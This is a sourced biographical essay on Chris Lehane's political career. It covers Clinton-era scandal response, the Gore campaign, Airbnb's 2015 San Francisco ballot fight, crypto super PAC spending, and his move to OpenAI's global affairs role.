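# Chris Lehane's political career and his arrival at OpenAI

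## The Clinton White House and the Gore campaign

Chris Lehane is an American lawyer and Democratic political operative who joined OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in 2024. He heads global affairs, OpenAI's name for its work on public policy, lobbying and relations with governments. He previously defended Bill Clinton's White House against investigators, was a spokesman for Al Gore's presidential campaign, ran a crisis consultancy, and worked for Airbnb and the crypto industry.

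The choice startled some of OpenAI's staff. In *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, the journalist Issie Lapowsky quotes a former employee who had thought of the company as a place for high-minded intellectuals. After The New Yorker profiled Lehane in October 2024, this person wondered why OpenAI employed him at all. That is one anonymous recollection, but Lehane did arrive with a reputation for political combat, much of it earned between 1995 and 2004. Profiles have repeated the same few stories about those years ever since, and some of those stories don't hold up well.

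Opposition research means gathering damaging facts about a political opponent, often to pass to reporters. Joshua Green, who wrote about it for The Atlantic in "Playing Dirty", explained the practice in 2004 on the radio programme On the Media, using Lehane as one of his examples. Howard Dean, a former governor of Vermont, was leading the race for the Democratic presidential nomination and attacking George W. Bush on national security when a story appeared that a nuclear plant in Vermont had the lowest safety rating in the country. Green thought Wesley Clark's campaign, where Lehane worked, was behind a steady stream of such stories. He saw nothing wrong with reporting opposition research, most of which comes from the public record, but he objected that readers never learn who supplied it or why.

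Rapid response means answering an attack or damaging story within the same news cycle. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate that spending with them. Super PACs date only from 2010, after the Clinton and Gore campaigns, but they matter a great deal to Lehane's later career.

### Posts and dates

Lehane went to high school in Kennebunk, Maine, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Mainer a general in Clark’s camp*. On a book tour in 2013, he told an Arkansas audience that he had started in politics in 1991, when a call to his dorm room brought him into Clinton's New Hampshire primary campaign. His first job was showing people from Arkansas how to get lawn signs into the ground after a frost. The Washington Examiner's *Chris Lehane’s big break* (2013) adds that he was at college in New Hampshire,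 which looks like a mistake because he had graduated from Amherst College, in Massachusetts, in 1990. In 1992 he was political director of the Clinton-Gore campaign in Maine.

The Computer History Museum's *Christopher Lehane*, a biography written before 2012 and promotional in tone, has the fullest list of his government posts. According to the biography, he finished Harvard Law School in 1994, served as special assistant counsel to the president from 1995 to 1997, became Vice President Gore's press secretary in 1998, and moved to the Gore campaign as press secretary in 2000. It also lists an undated stint as counselor to Andrew Cuomo, then housing secretary. Cuomo took that job in January 1997, so Lehane most likely worked for him in the gap before joining Gore.

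Other accounts differ from the biography. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group hostile to Lehane's present work, lists him as Gore's press secretary from 1994 and later as deputy campaign manager. The biography's dates are more believable. The deputy campaign manager title belonged to Mark Fabiani, Lehane's senior colleague in the White House and later his business partner.

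Lapowsky writes that Lehane worked to discredit the president's inquisitors at the height of the Monica Lewinsky scandal. But by the museum's dates, he left the Counsel's Office in 1997, and Clinton's affair with Lewinsky, a White House intern, did not become public until January 1998. He may well have helped anyway. As Gore's press secretary in 1998, he could hardly have avoided the subject, and his experience with the earlier scandals made him an obvious person to call. Still, the biography never mentions Lewinsky, though it readily promotes his achievements. It is safer to conclude that his work in the Counsel's Office concerned Whitewater and its offshoots, and that any part he had in the Lewinsky defence came later, in a different job.

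### How the scandal unit worked

Whitewater was an Arkansas land venture that the Clintons had invested in years before the presidency. By 1995, independent counsel Kenneth Starr and several congressional committees were investigating it, along with the firing of the White House travel office staff and the handling of papers after the suicide of Vince Foster, the deputy White House counsel.

Jane Sherburne, the lawyer who ran the White House response, described it in an August 2000 interview with Chris Bury, *jane sherburne*. She does not mention Lehane, who was a junior aide, so her account is better evidence of the method he learned than of what he did himself.

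When Sherburne first came to the White House in 1994, the president's senior political aides were handling the scandals themselves, which took time from their other work. That November, Republicans won both houses of Congress, and with them the power to issue subpoenas. Sherburne and Harold Ickes, a senior Clinton aide, planned a separate team to handle the scandals.

She began with a "task list", dated December 13, 1994, that set out 39 actual or possible scandals, each with tasks and a staff member's name. It became public after Congress obtained it in August 1996 and Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman who had once worked in the Counsel's Office, read from it on the House floor. In the Congressional Record's *White House Task List* (1996), Cox calls it a plan to keep the truth from Congress and the public. Some of the entries he quoted are routine for a defence lawyer, such as reviewing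 a file, interviewing an official or deciding on a strategy for releasing the Whitewater papers. Another was to research legal grounds for resisting the production of documents from Foster's office, which gives Cox's charge some support.

The next step was to separate scandal work from the president's regular business. His daily spokespeople would not discuss Whitewater, and the staff who lobbied Congress for his bills would not negotiate over subpoenas. Fabiani became the press contact for scandal questions. He dealt with the limited group of reporters who followed the details, and they stopped raising the subject with Mike McCurry, the president's press secretary. Sherburne also wanted facts to come from a few lawyers who knew them, because an answer passed around the whole West Wing would eventually come out wrong.

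She came to believe in giving reporters the facts before any interpretation. She told Bury that a good investigative reporter distrusts a characterisation that comes without the underlying facts and tries to get behind it. She lost at least one internal argument over this. In late 1996 she wanted to disclose that White House records suggested policy had come up at Clinton's meetings with a donor named Riady, but colleagues preferred to call the meetings social.

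Speed mattered as well. During her book tour in January 1996, Hillary Clinton told the radio host Diane Rehm that her side had once shown The New York Times all of its Whitewater documents. It had not, and the Times was preparing a story for the next day saying so. The unit found out who had managed the documents and what they had held back, had her admit the mistake publicly, and got the admission to the paper in time to affect the story. The system failed when the unit had no facts to give. In the summer of 1996, news broke that the White House held FBI background files on officials from earlier administrations. Sherburne knew nothing about it, and aides across the West Wing started looking for answers on their own.

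The Revolving Door Project gives a more cynical account of Whitewater, in which Lehane and Fabiani flooded the press with documents in the hope that nobody could boil them down into a damaging story. Sherburne's recollections support the disclosure but not the motive. She thought the White House should have turned over its Whitewater papers in 1993, when The Washington Post asked for them, because the refusal made reporters doubt everything she gave them later. She recalled that opponents of release in 1993 had the opposite expectation about volume, fearing that twenty boxes of papers would lead to false reports and new inquiries because people would not understand the transactions. Cox also complained in 1996 of getting too few documents, since the White House had at first handed over 1,000 of the 3,000 pages Congress wanted. The unit may have used the familiar litigation tactic of burying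 an opponent in paper, but the claim that it did so on purpose, with Lehane as an author of the plan, rests on a critic's summary written thirty years later.

### The 1995 memo

Lehane's best-known work from this period is a memo on what it called the "communication stream of conspiracy commerce", which Fabiani commissioned in 1995. Government Executive's *White House Sees Conspiracy* (1997) counted two and a half pages of argument and 330 pages of press clippings, so the usual description of the memo as a 332-page document is accurate but misleading.

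Robert Parry's 1997 article *Clinton Scandals* quotes that argument at length. According to the argument, wealthy conservatives and think tanks fund small publications such as The American Spectator, which print a damaging story. The story spreads on the internet, then reaches conservative American papers, either directly or through the British tabloids. Congressional committees then look into it, which gives the rest of the press a reason to treat it as real news.

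The memo's examples concerned Foster's death. In the first, an Arkansas state trooper claimed that a White House staffer had told him of the suicide hours before the White House officially knew, which fed theories of murder. London's Sunday Telegraph published the claim, two outlets financed by the conservative heir Richard Mellon Scaife repeated it, and it spread to the internet and the Washington and New York papers until a Senate inquiry took it up. The staffer denied it under oath, the documents supported her timetable, and the investigators could not substantiate the trooper's version. In the second example, a man billed as a handwriting expert, whom the memo identified as the head of a school for hypnotists, declared Foster's suicide note a forgery.

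These are good examples, and the claim about money has some support. ABC News' *Clinton White House's Conspiracy Theory of Right-Wing Conspiracy Theories* (2014) cites a 1999 Washington Post report that Scaife gave The American Spectator $2.3 million to look for incriminating stories about Clinton. But clippings that show the order in which papers printed a story cannot establish that the papers acted together, as "conspiracy" implies.

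Another weakness of the memo is that true stories can spread the same way as false ones, so a story's route into the press doesn't show whether it is true. The memo's own history is an example. The White House gave copies to reporters in 1995, and most of them ignored it. In January 1997 The Wall Street Journal's editorial page mentioned it, The Washington Times followed, and reporters then asked McCurry about it at his briefing. He said the memo was accurate and that the fuss proved the cycle it described, but this story was true, since the White House had written the memo.

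Conservatives called the memo paranoid, and The Washington Post ran a parody. Parry had some sympathy for the memo's complaint but thought it was a public relations blunder, and he reports that the controversy pushed Clinton to disown the idea of a conservative plot. When the Clinton Library released the memo in 2014, a columnist mentioned in it joked in The Washington Times (2014) that no journalist had called to ask whether he had really been conspiring. Lehane acknowledged writing the memo and said he stood by its premise.

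Lehane almost certainly did not coin the phrase "vast right-wing conspiracy", although Lapowsky says he did. The Detroit News had used those words in 1991, about British films, and an Associated Press story used them in 1995 about the Oklahoma City bombing. Hillary Clinton made the phrase famous on NBC's *Today* show on January 27, 1998, three years after Lehane wrote down the argument in his memo. The passages that journalists have quoted from the memo include the similar "a well-financed right-wing conspiracy industry operation", but not the phrase itself. The Washington Examiner says Lehane's report led to her remark, while Time's *Unsealed Clinton Docs Shed Light on ‘Vast Right-Wing Conspiracy’* says only that the memo may shed some light on the phrase's origins.

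### The 2000 campaign

As Gore's campaign press secretary, Lehane briefed reporters daily and travelled with the candidate full time. Fabiani joined in June 2000 to run communications and strategy. Newsweek had already nicknamed the pair the "Masters of Disaster" for their White House work.

Despite Lehane's reputation, the most effective opposition research of that race may have come from the Republicans. Green told On the Media that the Republican National Committee had hired Barbara Comstock, a lawyer who had investigated the Clinton scandals for a House committee. She assembled material on Gore almost as if preparing for a trial, and it helped change his public image from a stiff but competent technocrat to a serial exaggerator. Green counted this among the reasons Gore lost.

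Days before the election, a Maine television reporter revealed that police had arrested Bush for drunk driving there in 1976. Karl Rove, Bush's chief strategist, wrote in his 2010 memoir that he suspected Lehane of the leak and that the story had given Gore his lead in the popular vote. Lehane had gone to school one town over from Kennebunkport, where the arrest took place, but that is thin evidence, and the allegation remains unproven. The Gore campaign denied any involvement at the time, and Tom Connolly, a Democratic lawyer in Portland, said he had passed on the court record.

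Lehane's part in the Florida recount is also unclear. The Revolving Door Project says he "masterminded" the campaign's efforts to cast doubt on Bush's win in the state, in the same sentence that gives him Fabiani's title. As press secretary, he was one of the campaign's public voices, a very different role from directing its strategy. Bush's official margin was 537 votes, and any campaign that close would have questioned the count.

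### The consultancy and the rules of damage control

In 2001 the two men opened Fabiani & Lehane in California. Their clients included Southern California Edison during the state's energy crisis, Goldman Sachs during the 2008 financial crisis, and the cyclist Lance Armstrong. The Revolving Door Project also lists the Weinstein Company as a client the public had soured on, but the Weinstein job on record is publicity for Michael Moore's film *Sicko* in 2007, a decade before the abuse allegations against Harvey Weinstein became public. Lehane also kept working in politics. A former Maine Democratic official told the Bangor Daily News that his "nonstop spin" terrified rivals during the 2004 Clark campaign. In California he helped lead organised labour's opposition to Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger's agenda, and in 2010 he helped launch a union-backed group against Meg Whitman, the Republican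 candidate for governor. He also worked on ballot measures, which put proposed laws directly to voters. He was a lead strategist in the 2010 campaign that defeated an oil-industry measure against the state's climate law, and he led the 2012 campaign to close a tax loophole that favoured out-of-state companies. KCRW's *Chris Lehane* lists him as chief strategist of NextGen Climate, the super PAC founded mainly by the billionaire environmentalist Tom Steyer. Little in these campaigns fits the "deregulatory zeal" that Lapowsky attributes to him.

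In 2012 Lehane, Fabiani and the film-maker Bill Guttentag published *Masters of Disaster*, a book of ten "commandments" of damage control. The seventh is "Respond with Overwhelming Force". By Sherburne's account, the White House unit was more restrained and relied on separation, accuracy and quick correction. Her reason was practical: she told Bury that it is hard to go to war with somebody who has subpoena power. Rival candidates and advocacy groups, which a consultant may face instead, do not have that power.

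In a talk at Amherst College, which Lapowsky quotes, Lehane said that people who attack you should not get to do it "without having to pay some type of price". That meant "at least" telling the public who the attackers are, why they are doing it and how they hope to benefit. When his interviewer described this more bluntly as fighting back and making it hurt, Lehane agreed that this was exactly right. Exposure had already been tried on Scaife in 1995, when the memo named him as the man with the money and the file went to reporters.

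## Campaigns for Airbnb and the crypto industry

In May 2015, Airbnb, which runs a website for short-term rentals of rooms and homes, was facing a ballot measure in San Francisco, its home city. Lehane gave its executives his usual combative advice, telling them that you win a ballot campaign by driving the other side into the ground, according to the Daily Herald's *Airbnb's Chris Lehane rewriting Silicon Valley's political playbook*, a profile from about January 2017. The executives didn't much like the advice. Brian Chesky, the chief executive, didn't want to demonise city officials whose approval the company would still need. Airbnb hired Lehane as a consultant anyway, and the campaign attacked the measure more than the people behind it.

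### What Proposition F would have restricted

San Francisco had legalised short-term rentals in February 2015. Residents could rent out their homes for up to 90 nights a year while they were away, and without limit while they were living there. Proposition F would have capped both kinds of rental at 75 nights, banned short lets of in-law units (secondary flats within a house) and required hosts and websites to file reports every three months, according to Ballotpedia's *City of San Francisco Initiative to Restrict Short-Term Rentals, Proposition F*.

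The enforcement rules were a bigger threat to Airbnb than the cap. Thousands of San Francisco listings were online, but only several hundred hosts had registered with the city, and the law did not require websites to remove illegal listings. Proposition F would have made it a misdemeanour for a website to list an ineligible home, with fines of $250 to $1,000 a day for each listing. Neighbours within 100 feet could have sued both the host and the website. Ted Egan, the city's chief economist, calculated that an owner had to let a home for 123 to 241 nights a year to match the profit from a permanent tenant. On his numbers, the existing 90-night limit on absent hosts would have protected housing if hosts had obeyed it.

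The Revolving Door Project says the measure threatened to put Airbnb out of business. That seems exaggerated, since the rules covered only one city and the company was then worth about $20 billion. The more realistic danger was that other cities would copy a law that made the website responsible for its listings.

### How the No campaign won

Nicole Derse, whose firm 50+1 Strategies was the lead consultant, described the campaign in Campaigns & Elections' *How Airbnb Became A Mobilizing Tool In A Tech-Powered Victory*. Most San Franciscans supported home-sharing but also wanted it regulated, so defending Airbnb against regulation was unlikely to succeed. Her team called the measure "too extreme" and raised doubts about its details one at a time. The television ads showed a neighbour spying through binoculars and a woman asleep in bed while someone tracked her nights at home.

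Staff and volunteers knocked on more than 300,000 doors over 11 weeks and made about as many phone calls. The campaign directly contacted Airbnb's roughly 130,000 hosts and guests in the city. Hosts held house parties, organised their neighbours and told reporters how the income helped them pay their bills. Separate teams focused on Chinese-American voters, who owned many of the in-law units, and on young people who seldom voted.

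The campaign made one conspicuous mistake in October, when Airbnb put up billboards telling public agencies how to spend the $12 million in hotel tax from its rentals. On one, Airbnb said it hoped the library would use some of the money to stay open later. After widespread mockery, Airbnb apologised and took the billboards down.

On November 3, 2015, voters rejected Proposition F by 111,348 votes (55.59%) to 88,945. The No committee spent $9,064,180, or about $81 per No vote, and Airbnb had given it almost $8.5 million. Early reports of $113 per vote relied on a partial count. The two committees in favour spent $1,138,567, or about $13 per Yes vote. A figure of about $300,000 for their side is too low, since they had raised $778,488 by mid-October.

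Polls offer some evidence on whether the campaign caused the result. The No side's pollster, David Binder Research, found voters favoring the measure by 47% to 45% in July and opposing it by 52% to 36% in mid-September. Television ads began in the last week of August. These are one side's polls, but the final margin of 11 points makes the No side's September lead believable. Much of the shift therefore came within about three weeks of the first ad, before most of the door-knocking, and the lead then shrank somewhat.

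The No side also benefited from the city supervisors' decision to amend the rental law in July, which let opponents of the measure argue that the new rules deserved time to work. The mayor, the local Democratic Party and the San Francisco Chronicle all opposed the measure. Even so, Airbnb's money probably decided a race that had started even, and television ads likely helped more than the hosts did.

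Derse's turnout figures can't show how much the hosts mattered. She reports that 81% of the hosts and 70% of the guests whom the campaign contacted voted, but there is no comparison group, and campaigns tend to contact people who are likely to vote. She also credits field conversations with raising citywide turnout by 44%, which looks like a mistake because her other numbers imply that total turnout was about 45%.

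Patrick Hannan managed the campaign, and Derse lists Lehane as senior adviser. *Airbnb appoints former Clinton White House advisor to lead public policy* (Groden, 2015) reported that Airbnb announced his appointment as head of global policy and public affairs on August 27, so he joined the staff just as the ads were starting. The Daily Herald presents the mobilisation of Airbnb users as his project. Lehane may have seen better than others what they could do in an election, but by Derse's account, thousands of hosts had already testified at meetings and lobbied officials while the city was writing its first rental law in 2014.

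### Host clubs and deals with cities

Lehane's own contribution is easier to see after the vote. Airbnb announced plans for 100 "home-sharing clubs" around the world in 2016. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *tech giant Airbnb may set sights on L.A*, that there was "a real Airbnb/homesharing voter bloc", with more than 100,000 people in Los Angeles. That figure covered Airbnb's whole community there, and someone who booked a room once may not vote on the issue at all.

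By early 2017 Lehane's campaign managers had set up clubs of Airbnb hosts in 100 cities. Members wrote to newspapers, spoke at local meetings and organised street cleanings and toy drives. Lehane compared the clubs to medieval craftsmen's guilds, although a $30 billion company was organising them. Still, the hosts had their own interest to defend, and many needed the money.

Airbnb's relations with cities could turn hostile. In 2018 Michelle Wu, then a Boston city councillor, pushed for rules to keep investors from running apartments as short-term rentals. Airbnb emailed its users in the city and accused her of siding with the big hotels. The council passed restrictions anyway, and Airbnb sued, then settled in 2019. Lehane ran the company's global policy and communications at the time, so he was responsible for the approach, whether or not he was involved in the email.

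More often he offered a deal, and in more than 100 places he won permission for Airbnb to operate by having the company collect tourist taxes from its hosts. The Revolving Door Project calls these agreements a fig leaf. They brought cities revenue but didn't address the complaint that Airbnb was taking homes off the market. They also gave city governments a financial reason to want the rentals to continue.

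Airbnb and the cities found it harder to agree on data. Airbnb offered anonymised figures, which cities could use to study the market but not to find a particular host who was breaking the law. It cited hosts' privacy, a concern shared by John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group. He called the reporting that Proposition F required "an unprecedented data dump" and wanted officials to investigate specific violations instead. Lehane's terms also varied by city. Airbnb accepted host registration in Chicago while fighting it in San Francisco, and it agreed to limits on the number of nights a home could be rented in London and Amsterdam.

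Housing advocates argued that landlords were taking apartments off a market already short of them because they could earn more from tourists than from tenants. San Francisco's budget analyst estimated in May 2015 that Airbnb listings might have removed between 925 and 1,960 homes from the market. Egan thought the data were too weak to estimate the effect.

Airbnb replied that more than 80% of its hosts shared only the home they lived in, and that nearly three-quarters used the income to pay bills and stay in their homes. Lehane added that the real opposition came from hotels trying to eliminate competition. But an analysis by the news site FiveThirtyEight and the consultancy Airdna found that homes rented out for at least half the year brought in 30% to 50% of Airbnb's revenue in cities including San Francisco and New York. Airbnb disputed this. Both sets of figures could be right, since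 a small number of full-time rentals, the kind that matter for housing supply, can earn a large share of the revenue. Airbnb had records that could have settled the question but declined to release enough of them, so the uncertainty shouldn't count for much in its favour.

The San Francisco victory, on which Airbnb had spent $8.5 million, did not last long. In 2016 the supervisors passed an ordinance that exposed Airbnb to steep fines if its hosts failed to register. Airbnb sued, arguing that federal law protected websites from responsibility for what their users posted. It settled in 2017, accepting a different form of platform responsibility from the one it had campaigned to defeat.

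### From Airbnb to Coinbase

At Airbnb, Lehane also funded a super PAC in New York to support candidates friendly to the company. In 2014, before he joined Airbnb, tech investors and their relatives had put nearly $750,000 into defeating David Campos, a San Francisco supervisor and critic of the company, in a state Assembly race. Campos lost by two points and told the Los Angeles Times that the message was clearly that if you cross the tech companies, "there's going to be hell to pay". Reid Hoffman, an Airbnb director and the largest donor, said he had opposed Campos over an unrelated vote. Crypto companies later spent far more to defeat opponents of their industry in congressional races.

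Lehane told Axios' *Scoop* (2022) in January 2022 that he was leaving for a crypto investment fund. He was chief strategy officer of that fund, Haun Ventures, from March 2022 to April 2024, according to the proxy statement from Coinbase (2026), an American crypto exchange. The collapse of the exchange FTX in November 2022 damaged crypto's standing in Washington. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates investments, argued that many crypto tokens were securities and that companies trading them had to follow its rules. Losing that dispute could have made much of Coinbase's American business illegal. The industry wanted Congress to write friendlier rules.

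The Block's *Coinbase fills new advisory council with former US lawmakers* (2023) lists Lehane among the first members of Coinbase's Global Advisory Council, formed in May 2023. He was already doing other work for the company through his employer, Haun Ventures. Coinbase's *Management Change/Compensation Form 8 K* (2024), a securities filing, discloses a February 2023 contract under which Coinbase paid Haun $1 million a quarter for his services, to offset the cost of continuing to employ him. The contract ended in April 2024, and Coinbase appointed him to its board on July 24.

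### How Fairshake worked

Fairshake, a super PAC funded by crypto companies, registered on March 23, 2023, and spent heavily in the 2024 elections. It passed money to two affiliates, Defend American Jobs, which backed Republicans, and Protect Progress, which backed Democrats. Citation Needed's *FairShake*, a guide to the network by a critic of the industry, explains that this structure let Fairshake back candidates in both parties' primaries while calling itself nonpartisan.

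Most of the money came from Coinbase, the payments company Ripple, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and their staffs, who together gave about $136 million, according to DL News' *Who are the randos that donated to Fairshake, the pro-crypto super PAC?*. Public Citizen's *Cryptobros United* (2024) estimates that about $54 million of the $102 million crypto super PACs had raised by May 2024 came directly from corporate treasuries. Cooper (2026), a hostile commentator, puts the industry's total for the 2024 elections at $245 million.

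Fairshake's ads seldom mentioned crypto. Few voters chose a senator on that issue, so the group used whatever message might work in a particular race. Only politicians needed to make the connection to crypto, and they could see from public filings who had paid for the ads. Fairshake could therefore use an attack ad about drug companies to warn every other member of Congress to be careful about crypto.

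Spending on both parties made that warning more credible. In 2024 the network spent about $20 million in total to help Democrats Ruben Gallego of Arizona and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan win Senate seats, and about $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Its spending has since shifted towards Republicans. In the 2026 election cycle, Citation Needed counts $74.8 million spent supporting Republicans and $30.5 million supporting Democrats, plus $35.7 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans.

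Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* reported that Tim Scott, the Republican who took over the Banking Committee, said the industry "put Bernie Moreno in the Senate" in Brown's place. It may have, since Moreno won by less than four points. But Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11, and Brown would have had to run against that Republican advantage even without Fairshake.

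The primary defeats of House Democrats Jamaal Bowman and Cori Bush are weaker evidence of the crypto industry's power. Fairshake spent $2 million against Bowman and $1.5 million against Bush, according to The New Republic's *The Crypto Bros Are Taking Over Politics*, but both had also angered AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, whose super PAC spent several times as much. Two years later, White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto and AI super PACs won every safe race they entered, while most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates; their win rates are therefore a poor measure of their power.

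### The attack on Katie Porter

Fairshake's first big target was Katie Porter, a progressive congresswoman running for an open Senate seat in California. She had criticised crypto mining's energy use, but CoinDesk's *Crypto Political Group Fairshake Targets California Senate Candidate Katie Porter* (2024) found little else in her record on crypto. Fairshake reportedly worried that she would become an ally of Elizabeth Warren, the industry's most prominent critic in the Senate.

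The first video, in February 2024, accused Porter of taking campaign cash from big banks, drug companies and oil companies while claiming otherwise. A group funded by corporations paid for this attack on her independence from corporate money, the quality her supporters most admired. Fairshake broke its silence on crypto only once, when it appealed directly to young crypto holders to reject her, as described in CoinDesk's *Crypto Political Operation Targets California's Katie Porter by Undermining Her Base* (2024).

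Fairshake spent more than $10.7 million against Porter, out of the $11.3 million it had spent by early June, according to federal filings cited by Fortune (2024). Porter lost the March 5 primary with about 15% of the vote. California puts all candidates in one primary, and the top two advance to the general election regardless of party. Adam Schiff, a better-funded Democrat, and Steve Garvey, a Republican, each took just under 32%.

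To decide the race, the ads would have had to move roughly eight points of the whole electorate from Porter to Schiff in three weeks, or more if some of the votes she lost went elsewhere. $10 million was unlikely to do that in a state the size of California. Schiff also ran ads attacking Garvey as too conservative, which raised Garvey's profile among Republicans and helped him take the second place that Porter needed. Fairshake probably made her defeat worse, but she would most likely have lost anyway.

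Other politicians may not have made this calculation. They saw a little-known group spend more than $10 million against a candidate who had barely engaged with its issue, and they saw her lose. The attack could deter them even if it changed few votes.

### The House vote of May 2024

On May 22, 2024, the House passed the Financial Innovation and Technology for the 21st Century Act, known as FIT21, by 279 votes to 136, with 71 Democrats in favor. The bill would have moved much of the oversight of crypto from the Securities and Exchange Commission to the industry's preferred regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a smaller agency that oversees futures markets. The vote came 11 weeks after Porter's defeat, but the timing alone does not show that her defeat caused the bill to pass.

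Fear of Fairshake's money probably influenced some of those Democrats, since the group had $85 million available by early 2024 and had spent only a small part of it, according to Fortune (2024). But Democrats also had other reasons to vote yes. Six Democrats on the Financial Services Committee had supported the bill in July 2023, before most of Congress had heard of Fairshake. After FTX collapsed, many members wanted some federal rules, even imperfect ones. The White House opposed the bill but did not threaten a veto. Trump had also begun courting crypto owners that month, which gave Democrats a reason to compete for those voters.

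By early June, Fairshake had also spent more than $122,000 supporting each of two FIT21 negotiators, the Republican Dusty Johnson and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer. They were already working on the bill, so the money looks more like a reward for their position than the cause of it. The Senate never voted on the bill.

### Lehane's part in Fairshake

Lapowsky writes that Lehane "started" Fairshake. The Revolving Door Project says he led its entry into federal elections, and The Tech Oversight Project, another advocacy group critical of OpenAI, says Fairshake spokesman Josh Vlasto helped him do so. Neither group cites a document showing that Lehane founded Fairshake. Emilie Choi, Coinbase's chief operating officer, told Lapowsky that crypto was close to extinction in the United States "until Chris helped us flip DC on its head". She was well placed to know how much he had done, but she had good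 reason to praise a fellow insider, and her remark covers Coinbase's whole Washington effort.

The case that Lehane was a founder of Fairshake is good but circumstantial. Coinbase began paying for his services in February 2023, Fairshake registered the next month, and Coinbase became one of its largest donors. It would be surprising if Coinbase had paid $4 million a year for a political strategist and left him out of its biggest political project. However, the filing describes his work only as "professional and consulting services". He almost certainly advised Coinbase on its political strategy.

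The evidence that he ran Fairshake is much weaker. Vlasto was its spokesman, and none of these accounts shows Lehane choosing its targets, buying its ads or managing its staff. He was working for Coinbase when Fairshake attacked Porter, but his contract ended in April 2024, seven months before the general election in which the network spent most of its money. He kept a connection through the Coinbase board, which he joined less than two months after the company gave Fairshake another $25 million.

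## How he joined OpenAI and came to lead global affairs

OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By late Tuesday, the company had announced an agreement in principle for him to return with a new board, according to PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (2023). Lapowsky writes that Lehane helped Altman through the crisis as a consultant.

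That clause is almost everything on record about his role. Lapowsky interviewed 18 people, including former OpenAI employees and former colleagues of Lehane, but she doesn't attribute the claim to any of them. She also doesn't say who engaged him, whether anyone paid him or what he advised. The Revolving Door Project says he informally advised OpenAI and Altman for a time, but gives no dates. Haun Ventures still employed Lehane that November, and Coinbase was paying for his services, so it seems more likely that he helped an acquaintance for a few days than that he had a formal contract.

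Lehane's own account of how he joined OpenAI leaves out Altman's dismissal. *Sam Altman's political 'guru' on the US election and democratic AI* (Albergotti, 2024), an interview published by Semafor in October 2024, quotes him as saying he got to know Altman "a bit" when Altman was at Y Combinator, the start-up programme that Airbnb came out of. Lehane gave talks to founders there about policy and communications. After ChatGPT took off in November 2022, he contacted Altman a couple of times with advice, and those exchanges eventually led to talks about a job. He compared Altman to a long-shot presidential candidate who has suddenly won the nomination and is famous but not yet well known. When Albergotti brought up the dismissal later in the interview, Lehane answered with a memory of Altman defending universal basic income. He may have owed Altman confidentiality, or he may not have wanted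 to reopen the board's complaint.

### His titles at OpenAI

Lehane joined OpenAI in early 2024 as vice president of public works, according to Lapowsky. He didn't leave Haun Ventures until April, so either "early" means the spring or the two jobs overlapped. Lapowsky doesn't explain what public works covered. Judging by the name, it may have covered data centres and power supply, which Lehane was discussing in detail by that October.

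OpenAI told employees on August 30, 2024, that Lehane would be its head of global policy, The New York Times reported that day. *OpenAI, still haunted by its chaotic past, is trying to grow up* (2024), a longer Times article on the company's management that also ran in The Star, says he had "joined OpenAI this year". *OpenAI names political veteran Lehane as head of global policy, NYT reports* (2024), a Reuters article in The Star, gives his title as vice president of global policy and describes him as a member of the executive team. The Revolving Door Project dates his official entry into AI to August 2024, but it most likely mistook a promotion for a hiring.

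His present title, chief global affairs officer, appears in an Axios interview published on March 13, 2025. Albergotti still called him head of global policy on October 30, 2024, so he was probably promoted between those dates. No dated announcement of the promotion has been found, and it is unclear whether his duties changed too.

Some accounts kept using Lehane's old title. The Revolving Door Project's July 2026 profile gives his current title at the top, then describes OpenAI's lobbying in 2025 and 2026 as taking place under his leadership "as vice president of global policy". Using the old title was a minor error until January 2026, when OpenAI gave that title to Ann O'Leary.

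### The job under Anna Makanju

Lehane's predecessor, Anna Makanju, was vice president of global affairs. She had worked on technology regulation at Facebook and SpaceX and spent eight years in the Obama administration, including as a senior policy adviser to Vice President Joe Biden, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Anna Makanju*.

Makanju's best-known work at OpenAI was the effort to win lawmakers' trust after ChatGPT's release, which Lapowsky describes as partly an educational tour and partly a charm offensive. In May 2023 she sat behind Altman at a Senate hearing where he asked for independent audits and proposed that the government license companies developing large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. The licensing proposal was striking because OpenAI itself would have needed a license, which the government could have refused. Lawmakers called Altman's attitude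 "refreshing". He has since backed away from the proposal.

A former Biden administration official told Lapowsky that Makanju was "a straight shooter" who genuinely cared about AI safety. He hadn't worked directly with Lehane, so his praise isn't a comparison of the two. A former Obama official said Makanju was trying to get people to listen to OpenAI and see it as constructive.

Lapowsky reports as fact that Lehane replaced Makanju in August 2024. Her evidence that Makanju didn't want to go is weaker, because it comes from one anonymous former employee, who said the company had moved Makanju to a less prominent role against her will. That person could well have known, but was also a critic who had wondered why OpenAI employed Lehane at all and thought its policy team had become too aggressive. OpenAI declined to comment on personnel, and nobody has publicly confirmed the account.

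### Why OpenAI wanted a political operative

OpenAI has not explained why it chose Lehane, so its reasons can only be inferred from its circumstances in 2024. Makanju's approach suited a period when OpenAI was mainly addressing Congress and trying to be taken seriously. By the summer of 2024, the company had more specific requests for governments and more opponents.

State legislatures were one source of trouble for OpenAI. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the company opposed. A company dealing with many legislatures needs people who know governors, local interest groups and ballot campaigns, and Lehane had years of experience with all three.

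OpenAI also wanted to change its structure. The board of the original nonprofit controlled the organisation, and investors had no official say. The company needed their money. The Times put its annual revenue at more than $2 billion and cited one estimate that it was spending $7 billion a year. It was discussing an investment that would value it at $100 billion. It announced its restructuring plan that December, and nonprofit groups objected. Because state attorneys general oversee charities, the plan needed political support as well as legal work.

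Lehane also told Albergotti that the United States would need 50 gigawatts of power for AI data centres by 2030, roughly the output of 50 large nuclear reactors. He said no single company could supply that, so the industry would have to work with the federal government and probably the states. His work negotiating tax deals with cities for Airbnb was useful preparation, although power lines are much harder to arrange than tax agreements.

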